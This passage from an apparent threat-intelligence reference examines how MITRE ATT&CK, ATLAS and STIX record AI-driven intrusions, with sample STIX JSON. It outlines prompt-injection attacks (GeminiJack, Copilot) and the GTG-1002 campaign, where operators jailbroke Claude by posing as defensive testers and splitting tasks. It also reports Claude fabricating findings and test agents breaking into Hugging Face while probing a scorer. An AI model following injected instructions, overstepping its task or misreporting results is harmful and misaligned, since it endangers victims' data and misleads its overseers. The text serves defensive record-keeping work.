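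A campaign page also can't record disagreement. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Targets Mexican Government Data* (2026) reports that 195 million taxpayer records were among the stolen data and that Mexican authorities have denied any confirmed breach. STIX has an object type for such cases, the opinion, with a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A Mexican agency could publish an opinion that points to MITRE's campaign object, but MITRE's page would not change, and readers who don't receive the agency's data would not see the objection.

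ATT&CK's campaign pages leave out attackers' infrastructure by design, because ATT&CK covers behaviour. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated attacks on Mexican federal bodies, starting from an address the attackers used to receive stolen data. That address led to a certificate covering five subdomains, whose names hinted at their purposes, such as "geo" for geolocation. Other firms can block those subdomains, but they have to get them from Unit 42 or a STIX feed.

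Technique and software tables can also make two attackers look like one. Trend Micro found two campaigns in Latin America that used agentic AI against government and financial organisations. Both used Chisel and Neo-reGeorg, which tunnel traffic through a network, and CrackMapExec and Impacket, which help attackers move between Windows machines. The researchers think the groups are distinct, mainly because one works in Spanish and the other in Portuguese. If each group had an ATT&CK page, the two pages would list mostly the same software, and the languages would appear only in the descriptions.

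### What ATLAS covers

MITRE's companion catalogue, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), reuses many of ATT&CK's tactic names but defines them with an AI system as the target. In ATT&CK, for example, Initial Access means getting into a network. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the July 2026 edition of the data file, it means gaining access to "the AI system", and Lateral Movement means moving through the victim's AI environment, for instance to the databases that feed its models.

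Fourteen of the 16 tactics link to a counterpart in ATT&CK, and the exceptions are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Attack Staging means preparing an attack on a model, for example by poisoning its training data, though the name could be misread as using AI to prepare an intrusion. The Mexican attacker's scripts therefore don't belong under it.

The two catalogues differ despite the links between them. ATLAS's technique AML.T0000, Search Open Technical Databases, links to ATT&CK's T1596, but the ATLAS version is about finding out how the victim uses AI. ATLAS's July file still has a tactic called Defense Evasion, although ATT&CK replaced its own Defense Evasion in April with two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. A company that combines both catalogues has to sort out such differences itself.

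ATLAS includes methods that nobody has yet used in a real attack more readily than ATT&CK does. It labels each technique "Feasible" if researchers have shown that it works, "Demonstrated" if someone has made it work in a realistic test, and "Realized" if attackers have used it. For example, searching victims' technical blogs for details of their AI systems is Feasible, while collecting public AI models and datasets is Realized. ATT&CK's stricter rule keeps its catalogue closer to what attackers are known to do. ATLAS's approach gives defenders a name for an attack before it happens, which is useful because researchers in this field often find weaknesses before attackers do. Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) describes exercises based on ATLAS in which testers try prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

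Despite its scope, ATLAS also has entries on attackers who use AI. One covers obtaining generative AI, as T1588.007 does in ATT&CK. Generate Deepfakes overlaps with the audio and video sub-technique of T1683, but only the ATLAS entry always implies AI. Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM covers language models that talk victims into giving up information, which would fall under phishing or social engineering in ATT&CK. Generate Malicious Commands covers attackers who have a model write commands during an attack, as the PROMPTSTEAL malware did.

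Two analysts can describe the same fake video with different IDs, one from each catalogue, and software that compares only the IDs won't match them. Listing both IDs works better, and STIX allows this because an attack pattern can reference several catalogues. The record then also shows that AI made the video, which the ATT&CK ID alone would not.

### When the attacker hijacks the victim's agent

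A hijacked agent is both a target and an operator. Researchers demonstrated this with GeminiJack, an attack on Google's AI search service for companies. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) describes how the attack used malicious instructions in ordinary company material, such as Google Docs or calendar entries. When a search retrieved that material, the AI followed the instructions and sent company data to an outside server.

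ATLAS has a name for each step. Placing the instructions in a document is an indirect prompt injection (in a direct one, the attacker types them to the model himself). The sub-technique LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered also applies, because the instructions have no effect until someone's search retrieves the document. MITRE added that sub-technique in October 2025, along with Data from AI Services, for collecting information through an AI system, and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, for getting an agent to send data out with its own tools (MITRE's *Updates* (2025) has the full list). Since version 20, ATT&CK can also describe this theft, with entries for prompt injection and for data theft by AI agents. If the attacker hides the instructions in invisible Unicode characters, the version 19 technique for those applies too, and MITRE's text on it mentions prompt injection.

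A record can label each step of an incident separately, so analysts don't have to classify the whole incident as an attack on AI or an attack with AI.

However, the record also has to make clear whose agent it was, because what a defender can do depends on it. A company can log what its own agent reads and which tools it calls, and can limit its permissions. The programmer Simon Willison points out that an agent becomes dangerous in this way when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of the three would have stopped the GeminiJack theft. None of this works against an agent that the attacker runs, which the victim can detect only by its effects. The Mexican attacker's tools were of this second kind, even though they stole the same sort of data as in the GeminiJack theft.

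The useful test is who set up the agent and whether someone else then took control of it. The agent's location isn't enough to decide this. In the cloud intrusion described earlier, agents ran from the victim's account, but the attacker had put them there and only the attacker had ever used them.

The entry for a stolen login may not fit, either. Zenity Labs, which studies the security of AI agents, contributed a case study to ATLAS about Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An employee makes an ordinary request for a supplier's bank details, and an outside attacker uses prompt injection to make Copilot give fraudulent ones. A defender looking for T1078 (Valid Accounts), the ATT&CK technique for using real credentials, would find no attacker login because the attacker never takes over an account.

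### Whether technique names should mention AI

There is a good argument for leaving AI out of the names of most attacks that use it. MITRE ATT&CK classifies a scan of a company's network as T1046 whether a person or an AI agent runs it, because the attacker wants the same thing and the defender looks for the same connections. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) says that MITRE takes this approach, focusing on behaviour rather than tools, and adds that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions.

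Separate names would also require analysts to know whether an attacker used AI, which they often can't tell from their logs. If ATT&CK had one entry for phishing and another for AI phishing, analysts would have to guess which to use, and a firm that searched only for the first would miss reports filed under the second.

In a talk listed in *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, the programme of MITRE's conference on the catalogue, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argues that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years and that new technologies create an illusion of change. This is good evidence that defenders should keep working on familiar techniques, but weaker evidence about AI, because technique counts don't show who or what carries out a technique. If AI agents took over every network scan, for example, the count for T1046, which covers such scans, might not change.

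The trace can also differ, since ARTEX works much faster than a person typing. A security team that knows it is facing an agent rather than a person should probably cut off the compromised account at once, before finishing its analysis, because the next step may come within seconds.

When AI makes a new behaviour possible, such as hijacking a company's assistant through a calendar entry, the behaviour needs its own name, and MITRE started adding such names in version 20 of ATT&CK. When AI carries out an old behaviour, the old name should stay, and the analyst should record separately that AI was involved and how they know. T1683 has sensibly neutral wording, but the involvement of AI is lost unless someone records it elsewhere, and ATT&CK offers only free text for this. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) match 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned to ATT&CK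 techniques and call for new categories to cover what the existing ones miss.

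## A worked example of an AI-run intrusion recorded in STIX

ATT&CK campaign pages record most facts about an attacker's use of AI as free text. STIX might do better, because it has more types of object and producers can extend it. The espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 is a good test. Anthropic runs the model the group used, so it could observe the attack and publish details that victims could not have found in their own logs.

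### What GTG-1002 did

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that ran largely on Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It disclosed the case on 13 November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

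Claude Code lets the Claude model read files, write programs and run commands on a computer. The attackers connected it to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving AI applications access to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers a model a list of functions, such as opening a web page. The model picks a function, and the server carries it out and returns the result. GTG-1002 had servers for running commands on penetration-testing machines, controlling a browser, analysing code, testing suspected vulnerabilities and confirming whether an exploit had worked. These servers mostly used ordinary open-source security tools, and the attackers' own programming went into connecting them.

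Claude split each intrusion into small tasks, such as checking a credential, and passed them to other instances of itself. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms and told Claude it was taking part in defensive testing. The deception worked long enough for the campaign to start, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection.

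Human operators chose the targets, then mainly decided whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to reach other systems, and which data to take and keep. Between these decisions, Claude mapped networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested credentials on internal systems and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. It also kept notes so the operators could resume an intrusion days later or pass it to colleagues. Anthropic found evidence that the group handed lasting access to other teams.

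Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on request volumes, tempo and patterns of activity, but it doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work. The human share was probably smaller when measured in time. In Anthropic's example of an exploitation sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In its example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People therefore account for 1% to 14% of the working time in these examples. A record that gives only "80 to 90%" would be hard to compare with another company's figure.

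At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Anthropic says this proves that the attackers used an autonomous model and were not just asking an assistant for help. The rate rules out a person typing each request, but an ordinary script can send requests just as fast, so the rate alone doesn't show that Claude chose the steps. Anthropic's description is ambiguous on this point. It describes Claude as splitting up the attacks, but also says that the framework's "orchestration logic" tracked progress and managed the move from one phase to the next.

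Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which could see only what passed through Claude. MITRE added the campaign to ATT&CK in version 19, but its entry, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, cites only two Anthropic publications and therefore isn't independent confirmation. Anthropic's public report contains no domains, addresses or file hashes, so a STIX record based on it can't include any indicators.

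### Recording the group and the campaign

Like the earlier ones, the JSON fragments below leave out the version number and the creation and modification times. Their IDs are invented. The first object describes the group.

```json
{
  "type": "intrusion-set",
  "id": "intrusion-set--3b8f1c62-5d0e-4a97-9c41-e27a60d8b5f3",
  "name": "GTG-1002",
  "description": "Anthropic attributes this group to Chinese state sponsorship.",
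  "goals": ["Collect intelligence from technology companies and governments"],
  "resource_level": "government"
}
```

OASIS defines an intrusion set as a set of behaviours and resources that analysts believe a single organisation is behind. Analysts can use one before they know who is responsible, which suits GTG-1002. MITRE's *The ATT&CK Specification* also represents ATT&CK groups as intrusion sets.

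Recording the group's sponsor is harder than recording its name. A producer can link an intrusion set to a location with an "originates-from" relationship, but OASIS warns against using that relationship for attribution, and a location object for China represents the territory, not its government. To name the sponsor in a structured way, the producer needs a threat actor object, which OASIS reserves for people, groups and organisations believed to have malicious intent. The producer can express doubt with the "confidence" field, a number from 0 to 100 that most STIX objects can have. This would be useful here because Anthropic states the attribution firmly, while MITRE's entry uses the word "likely".

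The campaign object holds what the group did in a particular period.

```json
[
  {
    "type": "campaign",
    "id": "campaign--91e4d7a0-2c6b-4f38-8b15-7fd03a9c62e8",
    "name": "GTG-1002 espionage campaign, 2025",
    "description": "Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The exact start date is unknown.",
    "first_seen": "2025-09-15T00:00:00Z",
    "objective": "Collect intelligence from about 30 organisations"
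  },
  {
    "type": "relationship",
    "id": "relationship--10c9f3b7-6e25-4d8a-9f01-a7d4825be63c",
    "relationship_type": "attributed-to",
    "source_ref": "campaign--91e4d7a0-2c6b-4f38-8b15-7fd03a9c62e8",
    "target_ref": "intrusion-set--3b8f1c62-5d0e-4a97-9c41-e27a60d8b5f3"
  }
]
```

OASIS requires timestamps to be exact to the second, but Anthropic said only "mid-September", so the producer has to invent a precise time, such as midnight on 15 September, and explain it in the description. A program that sorts campaigns by date will still treat the invented time as fact. The "last_seen" field is optional, and it's better to leave it out because Anthropic gave no end date for the attacks.

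### Recording the victims

Anthropic didn't name the targets, but an identity object can also represent a whole class of organisations.

```json
[
  {
    "type": "identity",
    "id": "identity--c05a7e19-84d3-4b62-a7f0-1e9b35c8d246",
    "name": "Large technology companies",
    "identity_class": "class",
    "sectors": ["technology"]
  },
  {
    "type": "relationship",
    "id": "relationship--84f6a2d1-0b7e-4c59-8a3d-e5190cb7f264",
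    "relationship_type": "targets",
    "source_ref": "campaign--91e4d7a0-2c6b-4f38-8b15-7fd03a9c62e8",
    "target_ref": "identity--c05a7e19-84d3-4b62-a7f0-1e9b35c8d246"
  }
]
```

The producer would add similar objects for financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Software at a chemical company could then find the campaign by searching for the company's sector.

"Targets" covers both failed and successful attacks, so it doesn't distinguish the handful of victims from the roughly 30 targets. A campaign can have a "compromises" relationship only with infrastructure, so the producer would need an object for each network the attackers entered. OASIS's *Incident Extension Suite* handles this better. It lets a producer record each intrusion as a fuller incident object, which "targets" an organisation and also "impacts" it if the attack does harm. Its "led-to" relationship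 could record that one intrusion made another possible.

### Recording the techniques and the tools

A "uses" relationship from the campaign to T1046, MITRE's object for network scanning, records that GTG-1002 scanned networks, but not that Claude did the scanning.

OASIS defines relationships in which a campaign, an intrusion set, a threat actor or malware uses a technique, but none in which a tool does. Producers may create their own pairs, so they can still link Claude Code to MITRE's T1046. But that object represents network scanning in general, so the link would only show that Claude Code can scan networks. A producer can instead create an attack pattern for how GTG-1002 scans networks and link Claude Code to that. OASIS gives a similar example, an attack pattern named "Spear Phishing as Practiced by Adversary X".

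```json
[
  {
    "type": "attack-pattern",
    "id": "attack-pattern--f47c03e5-9a1d-4e26-8d7b-53b0a8f6c914",
    "name": "Network scanning as practised by GTG-1002",
    "description": "Claude catalogued internal services without step-by-step human direction.",
    "external_references": [
      { "source_name": "mitre-attack", "external_id": "T1046" }
    ]
  },
  {
    "type": "tool",
    "id": "tool--6d2f90b8-e13c-4875-b6a4-08c7f5e1932d",
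    "name": "Claude Code",
    "description": "Anthropic's AI coding assistant. Anthropic did not publish the model version.",
    "tool_types": ["ai-agent"]
  },
  {
    "type": "relationship",
    "id": "relationship--b2d70e4c-95a8-4136-bf62-38c1e6f09a5b",
    "relationship_type": "uses",
    "source_ref": "attack-pattern--f47c03e5-9a1d-4e26-8d7b-53b0a8f6c914",
    "target_ref": "tool--6d2f90b8-e13c-4875-b6a4-08c7f5e1932d"
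  }
]
```

Another "uses" relationship would connect the campaign to this attack pattern. A recipient could then see that GTG-1002 carried out its scans with Claude Code. If the producer adds an attack pattern for each technique, standard STIX can show which steps involved the AI. This adds several objects per technique, and software that compares only object IDs won't match the new attack pattern to T1046 unless it also checks the T-number in the external reference.

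"ai-agent" isn't one of OASIS's suggested tool types. The list is open, so the value is valid, although OASIS lets validation software issue a warning about it. The tool object's version field would hold the version of Claude Code, which can run with different models. No standard field holds the model, so it has to go in the description.

In one step of the campaign, the operators attacked an AI system by deceiving Claude into helping them. The producer can add this to the record as another attack pattern, using the ATLAS technique LLM Jailbreak. The record still shouldn't list Anthropic as a target, since the group wanted other organisations' data and used Claude to get it.

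Last come the attackers' own machines.

```json
[
  {
    "type": "infrastructure",
    "id": "infrastructure--28a6be4f-70d9-4c13-95e8-b4d1f7032ca6",
    "name": "GTG-1002 penetration-testing machines",
    "description": "Ran security tools that Claude called through MCP servers.",
    "infrastructure_types": ["reconnaissance"]
  },
  {
    "type": "relationship",
    "id": "relationship--0f3c7a9e-b561-4e08-9d27-f18a4c60e5b3",
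    "relationship_type": "uses",
    "source_ref": "tool--6d2f90b8-e13c-4875-b6a4-08c7f5e1932d",
    "target_ref": "infrastructure--28a6be4f-70d9-4c13-95e8-b4d1f7032ca6"
  }
]
```

The standard's summary table didn't include the "uses" relationship from a tool to infrastructure until it was corrected in April 2025, according to OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* (2025). An infrastructure object can also have "consists-of" relationships with particular addresses and domains. These addresses and domains would be the most useful part for a firewall, but Anthropic didn't publish any.

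The following table lists what remains in the descriptions.

| Fact about GTG-1002 | Where a standard record holds it |
|---|---|
| The model was Claude | Description of the tool |
| Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work | Description of the campaign |
| People approved exploitation, credential use and data theft | Description of the campaign |
| Several operations per second at peak | Description of the campaign |
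| Claude reported results that were false | Description of the campaign |
| Which techniques Claude carried out | Relationships, if the producer writes an attack pattern for each |

MITRE's entry also records such details in its description, which includes Claude Code, MCP, the crafted prompts and "minimal human involvement", but not AI's estimated 80 to 90% share of the work, the points where people gave approval or the speed of the operation. Anthropic contrasts GTG-1002 with an earlier case that it calls "vibe hacking", in which people directed the operation throughout. Without the descriptions, standard records of the two cases could look alike, because both would show a campaign that used an AI tool.

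### Where the AI agent belongs

The record above classifies Claude Code as a tool. OASIS defines a tool as legitimate software that threat actors can use in attacks, such as a network scanner or a remote desktop program, and it forbids using the tool object to describe malware. Claude Code fits this definition, since millions of developers could have it installed for ordinary work. But the way GTG-1002 used it doesn't fit, because Claude decided what to look at next based on what it had found, whereas a network scanner scans the addresses that someone gives it.

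OASIS defines malware as malicious code, generally a program that someone inserts into a system, usually covertly, to compromise the victim's data or systems. Claude Code isn't malicious code, and the attackers ran it from their own side. Labeling it as malware might also cause a recipient's software to block it on developers' machines.

The framework that the attackers built around Claude Code is harder to classify. It isn't legitimate software, so it doesn't meet the definition of a tool. It can be recorded as malware under its own name, even though it wasn't inserted into a victim's system. OASIS says only that malware is "generally" inserted, and its list of malware types includes the exploit kit, which typically runs on the attacker's own web server. A framework like ARTEX, which its developer published for testing defences, is closer to a tool. MITRE has to make the same choice for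 ATT&CK, whose software entries become either malware or tool objects in STIX.

Infrastructure has the broadest definition, covering systems, software services and the resources behind them when they support some purpose. The attackers' penetration-testing machines and MCP servers clearly belong there. Anthropic's service, which ran the model, technically fits too, but a producer who recorded it as attack infrastructure would be labelling a service that many customers use lawfully. It would be more accurate to list the accounts the attackers opened, using STIX's observable for user accounts.

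The best way to record the agent in standard STIX is to split it into a tool (Claude Code), malware (the framework) and infrastructure (the machines). Each object is correct and points to something a defender or provider can act on. But none of them represents the whole system that chose the next step, so a recipient has to reconstruct that system from the relationships between the objects.

### How STIX extensions work

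A producer who needs more than the standard objects can extend STIX. The two common ways are to define a new object type, with its own name and fields, or to add fields to an existing type through a property extension. The producer normally puts these added fields in a separate block within the object, under the common property "extensions". STIX also allows them to appear beside the standard ones, but OASIS's *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025) advises against this in most cases.

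Each extension needs an extension definition object, which defines the new fields. It must have a name, a version, a schema and a list of the kinds of extension it contains. It must also identify its creator, who is responsible for the new fields, whereas the creator of an ordinary STIX object can stay anonymous. The extension block in each record includes the ID of this object, so a recipient can look up the definition.

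An extension can't change what the standard already defines, so it can't add a value to a closed list, such as the five-point scale of the opinion object. It can document additional values for an open list, as the OASIS policy shows with the programming language Zig. A group of companies could document "ai-agent" as a tool type in an extension, so that they all write it the same way.

The policy, a draft dated 31 March 2025, describes what authors should supply:

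- a JSON schema, which is a machine-readable set of rules for checking that a record uses the new fields correctly
- the extension definition object
- documentation in the style of the STIX standard
- example records that pass the schema's checks
- preferably, code that adds the extension to OASIS's Python library, with tests for both valid and invalid records

Private extensions don't have to follow these guidelines, although OASIS encourages their authors to try. Extensions in OASIS's public collection, the Common Object Repository, should follow most of them. Contributors to the repository must sign a licence agreement. OASIS then controls the copy in the repository, but contributors can keep developing their own copy under a different name.

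Companies that trust one another can therefore start using an extension at once, without asking OASIS. Making the extension part of STIX takes longer. The committee has to vote to accept it as a candidate, a working group can then develop it, and the committee reviews the result before adding it to a draft of the next standard. If the extension reaches the final version, the separate block disappears and the new fields become ordinary ones. OASIS says it would then be best for interoperability to accept records in both forms while warning about the old one.

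MITRE's popular STIX data includes custom object types, such as "x-mitre-tactic", that use the naming convention of an older method of customising STIX. OASIS now advises producers to use extension definitions instead, because future versions of STIX might not support the older method.

### An extension for the missing facts

The following extension is an illustration written for this reference and is not part of any published standard. It adds fields to the "uses" relationship between a campaign and an AI tool. Most of these fields would be wrong on the tool object because the facts they record, such as the tool's share of the work, vary between attackers. GTG-1002 had Claude Code do 80 to 90% of the work, while another attacker might use it only to fix a script.

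```json
{
  "type": "extension-definition",
  "id": "extension-definition--7a3e5d18-c6f2-49b0-8e74-2d0b91f6a35c",
  "created_by_ref": "identity--d5b82f06-1e7c-4a39-b390-64f8ce07a1d2",
  "name": "AI use in a campaign",
  "description": "What an AI system did in a campaign, and how the producer knows.",
  "schema": "Adds these fields to a 'uses' relationship. Required: ai_role (assistant, operator or unknown) and evidence_source. Optional: model_name, work_share_min and work_share_max (percent), work_share_basis, human_decisions, peak_speed, known_errors.",
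  "version": "1.0.0",
  "extension_types": ["property-extension"]
}
```

The schema here is plain text, which the standard allows. To satisfy the OASIS policy, the author would have to write it as a JSON schema and add the documentation and examples. For GTG-1002, the relationship then looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "relationship",
  "id": "relationship--5e81c9a3-d470-4f2b-a6d8-0c7b3f9e1254",
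  "relationship_type": "uses",
  "description": "Claude did most of the tactical work. People approved the main escalations.",
  "source_ref": "campaign--91e4d7a0-2c6b-4f38-8b15-7fd03a9c62e8",
  "target_ref": "tool--6d2f90b8-e13c-4875-b6a4-08c7f5e1932d",
  "extensions": {
    "extension-definition--7a3e5d18-c6f2-49b0-8e74-2d0b91f6a35c": {
      "extension_type": "property-extension",
      "ai_role": "operator",
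      "evidence_source": "model-provider",
      "model_name": "Claude",
      "work_share_min": 80,
      "work_share_max": 90,
      "work_share_basis": "Anthropic's estimate of tactical work",
      "human_decisions": [
        "choose target",
        "approve exploitation",
        "approve use of stolen credentials",
        "choose data to take and keep"
      ],
      "peak_speed": "multiple operations per second",
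      "known_errors": ["reported credentials that did not work"]
    }
  }
}
```

An analyst can now search for all campaigns in which AI acted as an operator, however the producer worded the description. Almost any producer can fill in the two required fields. A victim that suspects an agent because of the attack's speed could enter "unknown" as the role and its own logs as the evidence. Only a model provider, or someone who finds the attacker's server, is likely to know which decisions humans made or how much of the work the AI did.

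The evidence field matters because a recipient should trust an estimate from the model's provider more than a guess from timings. The extension also needs a field for the basis of the percentage, because a company that counts minutes could report 99% for an attack that Anthropic would put at 85%. This field shows that the two figures have different bases, but they remain hard to compare.

### What other recipients see

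Recipients don't have to support an extension. OASIS lets them ignore any they aren't interested in, and validation software must by default accept a record whose extension it doesn't know. To a company that has never heard of this one, the relationship amounts to the following:

```json
{
  "type": "relationship",
  "id": "relationship--5e81c9a3-d470-4f2b-a6d8-0c7b3f9e1254",
  "relationship_type": "uses",
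  "description": "Claude did most of the tactical work. People approved the main escalations.",
  "source_ref": "campaign--91e4d7a0-2c6b-4f38-8b15-7fd03a9c62e8",
  "target_ref": "tool--6d2f90b8-e13c-4875-b6a4-08c7f5e1932d"
}
```

The company's software still records that the campaign used Claude Code, and its analysts can read the description, but they can't search for the AI's role or for the human decisions. So it is worth repeating the extension's most important facts in the description.

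A new object type, such as an "ai-agent" object, would be less useful to this company. Its software could accept the object, and the campaign's relationship to it, without being able to interpret any of the object's fields. However, a new type would let producers link several campaigns to the same agent or framework and add to a shared description of it. A producer could combine the two approaches by keeping the standard tool object and adding fields only for facts that hold in every campaign, such as the models a framework can use.

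An extension is also more useful when more producers adopt it. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each wrote their own, one might record the share of work as a percentage and another as a level from one to five, and a recipient would need software for each. OASIS set up its repository partly so that people can find existing extensions before writing new ones.

### Other proposals to extend STIX for AI

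Most published work on extending STIX for AI does not concern attackers who use AI. Krawczyk and colleagues' proposed indicators, for example, describe attacks on AI systems. They could help a company recognise a poisoned model, but they wouldn't help with GTG-1002, because the group deceived Claude through its prompts and didn't alter the model.

MITRE also distributes ATLAS as STIX data, so a producer can link a campaign to the few ATLAS entries on attackers who use AI, such as Generate Malicious Commands, without an extension. But these entries describe methods and have no place to record how much of the work the AI did or which decisions humans made.

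Several research groups use language models to convert written threat reports into STIX objects. This could make records faster to produce, but the models can fill in only the fields that exist. A model converting Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 would have to put the approval points in a description, as a human analyst would.

Guru and colleagues' call for new ATT&CK categories comes closest to GTG-1002 because it concerns attackers who use AI. But a new technique name in ATT&CK would not by itself give producers a field for recording how much the AI did. For now, producers who want such fields have to define their own.

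## Who counts as the threat actor when software agents act

A STIX extension can record how much of an attack an AI agent carried out, but it doesn't identify who is responsible. STIX has a separate object for that, the threat actor, which its designers intended to represent people.

### Threat actor, intrusion set and identity

OASIS defines threat actors as "actual individuals, groups, or organizations believed to be operating with malicious intent". On an ordinary reading, a threat actor must be a person or a group of people whom someone believes to mean harm, though the producer of the record doesn't have to prove that intent. The older STIX 1.2.1 was more explicit on this point, listing "presumed intent" among the things its threat actor records covered.

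Suppose analysts notice that three campaigns used GreyKettle and the same kind of server. They can group the campaigns under an intrusion set without knowing who ran them. If police later trace the attacks to a gang, the producer adds a threat actor object for the gang. An "attributed-to" relationship can link that object to an identity object with the gang's real name. Having an identity object doesn't imply any intent. Victims, producers of records and whole industries have them, and an AI agent could too, since OASIS's suggested identity classes include "system". Calling the agent a threat actor would add the claim that it means harm.

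Companies that name attackers work in a similar order. Microsoft gives a group it is still investigating a provisional name beginning with "Storm". Once it knows more, it gives the group a lasting name, ending in "Typhoon" for groups based in China and "Sleet" for those tied to North Korea.

### When a person steers the agent or sets its goal

The definition works well when a person directs an agent step by step. The Mexican attacker, for example, is the threat actor, and Claude Code is a tool. GTG-1002 fits too, because its operators chose the targets and approved the main escalations.

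The right approach is less clear when a person sets the goal and the agent finds the victims. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub, where developers publish code, for OAuth application secrets, which applications use to log in to cloud services. The agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the affected organisations. Help Net Security reports that in one case an agent went from searching GitHub to taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for passwords and keys, in five minutes. Any organisation whose developers had published a secret could become a victim, and the operator might learn its name only afterwards.

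The operator is still the threat actor, because OASIS requires malicious intent but not intent towards a particular victim. But other parts of the record become misleading. If the agents broke into a hospital, a "targets" relationship from the campaign to the hospital would suggest that the attackers were interested in hospitals. Linking the campaign to an identity object for a class, such as "organisations with secrets in public code", would be more accurate. A recipient could then check whether it belongs to that class.

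OASIS defines the "sophistication" field as the skill or training an actor must have to perform the attack. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that people with minimal technical expertise can use the tool to run complex intrusions. An analyst who judges an operator's skill by the complexity of the intrusion could therefore rate it far too high.

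OASIS also suggests roles for threat actors. The "director" role, for someone who sets the goals, fits an ARTEX operator well. The "agent" role is meant for people who carry out attacks, either independently or at someone else's direction. A producer who chose it to show that an AI agent took part would lead recipients to look for a human accomplice.

### When nobody intended the attack

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack while working on a test of their hacking ability, and it moved to contain them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700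 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked.

As far as is publicly known, no person wanted an attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to understand a scorer, which is hard to describe as malice. OpenAI is an organisation, but it did not direct them to attack. STIX's definition of a threat actor therefore fits neither. A producer could name OpenAI anyway, name the agents, or leave the threat actor out, and each choice could mislead recipients.

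| Threat actor in the record | What a recipient might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company attacks others on purpose, and firms should block its services |
| The agents | A distinct adversary exists, and later attacks with the same model are its work |
| None | An unidentified attacker is still at large |

Naming the developer as the threat actor would also be a bad general rule. It would put Anthropic in that role for GTG-1002's campaign, even though the group had deceived Anthropic's model. OpenAI is responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion because it ran the agents as well as built them. Naming only the agents would hide that, and a victim in the middle of an intrusion needs to know whom to call to shut them down.

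STIX does make some room for accidents. Its suggested motivations for threat actors include "accidental", and one suggested type is "insider-accidental", for a trusted person who unintentionally exposes their own organisation to harm. A producer could enter OpenAI as a threat actor with an accidental motivation. But this would contradict the definition of a threat actor, and software that lists threat actors by name would put OpenAI alongside Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group.

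IT teams would learn more from an incident object that records responsibility and intent separately. As before, the JSON omits some fields and uses invented IDs.

```json
[
  {
    "type": "incident",
    "id": "incident--3e7a90c4-51bd-4f62-9a08-c6d2f1b7e845",
    "name": "Intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026",
    "description": "AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test broke in. Responsible for the agents: OpenAI. Human intent to attack: none known. Sources: OpenAI and METR, August 2026."
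  },
  {
    "type": "identity",
    "id": "identity--a1f4c728-0e95-4b3d-8c67-52d90be6f31a",
    "name": "OpenAI",
    "identity_class": "organization"
  },
  {
    "type": "relationship",
    "id": "relationship--6c05d8e2-9b74-4a1f-b3c8-e7f20a4196d5",
    "relationship_type": "related-to",
    "description": "OpenAI operated the agents and contained them.",
    "source_ref": "incident--3e7a90c4-51bd-4f62-9a08-c6d2f1b7e845",
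    "target_ref": "identity--a1f4c728-0e95-4b3d-8c67-52d90be6f31a"
  }
]
```

"Related-to" is the vaguest relationship in STIX, so the important facts are again in the free-text description. It names the sources because OpenAI has an interest in how others judge its intent. METR doesn't share that interest, but it studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning, which are better evidence of the agents' goals than of what OpenAI's staff wanted.

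A producer writing on 16 July would have had good reason to leave the actor out, because OpenAI had not yet identified its agents. After 20 July, leaving it out would mislead readers. STIX lets a producer publish a new version of an object under the same ID, but it has no standard way to distinguish "we don't know who did this" from "nobody meant to do this".

Australia said in September that an autonomous OpenAI agent had breached a government health statistics portal in June, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. An analyst recording that breach would face the same choice, unless somebody directed the agent to attack.

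### Why a shared framework says little about who attacked

When people did intend an attack, analysts still have to identify them, partly by comparing the techniques and tools used with those of earlier attacks. This method assumes that each group has distinctive habits. In one intrusion, Microsoft investigators (2026) realised that a second attacker was active in the network because they found custom backdoors and a way of loading malicious code that they didn't associate with the first attacker, Storm-2603.

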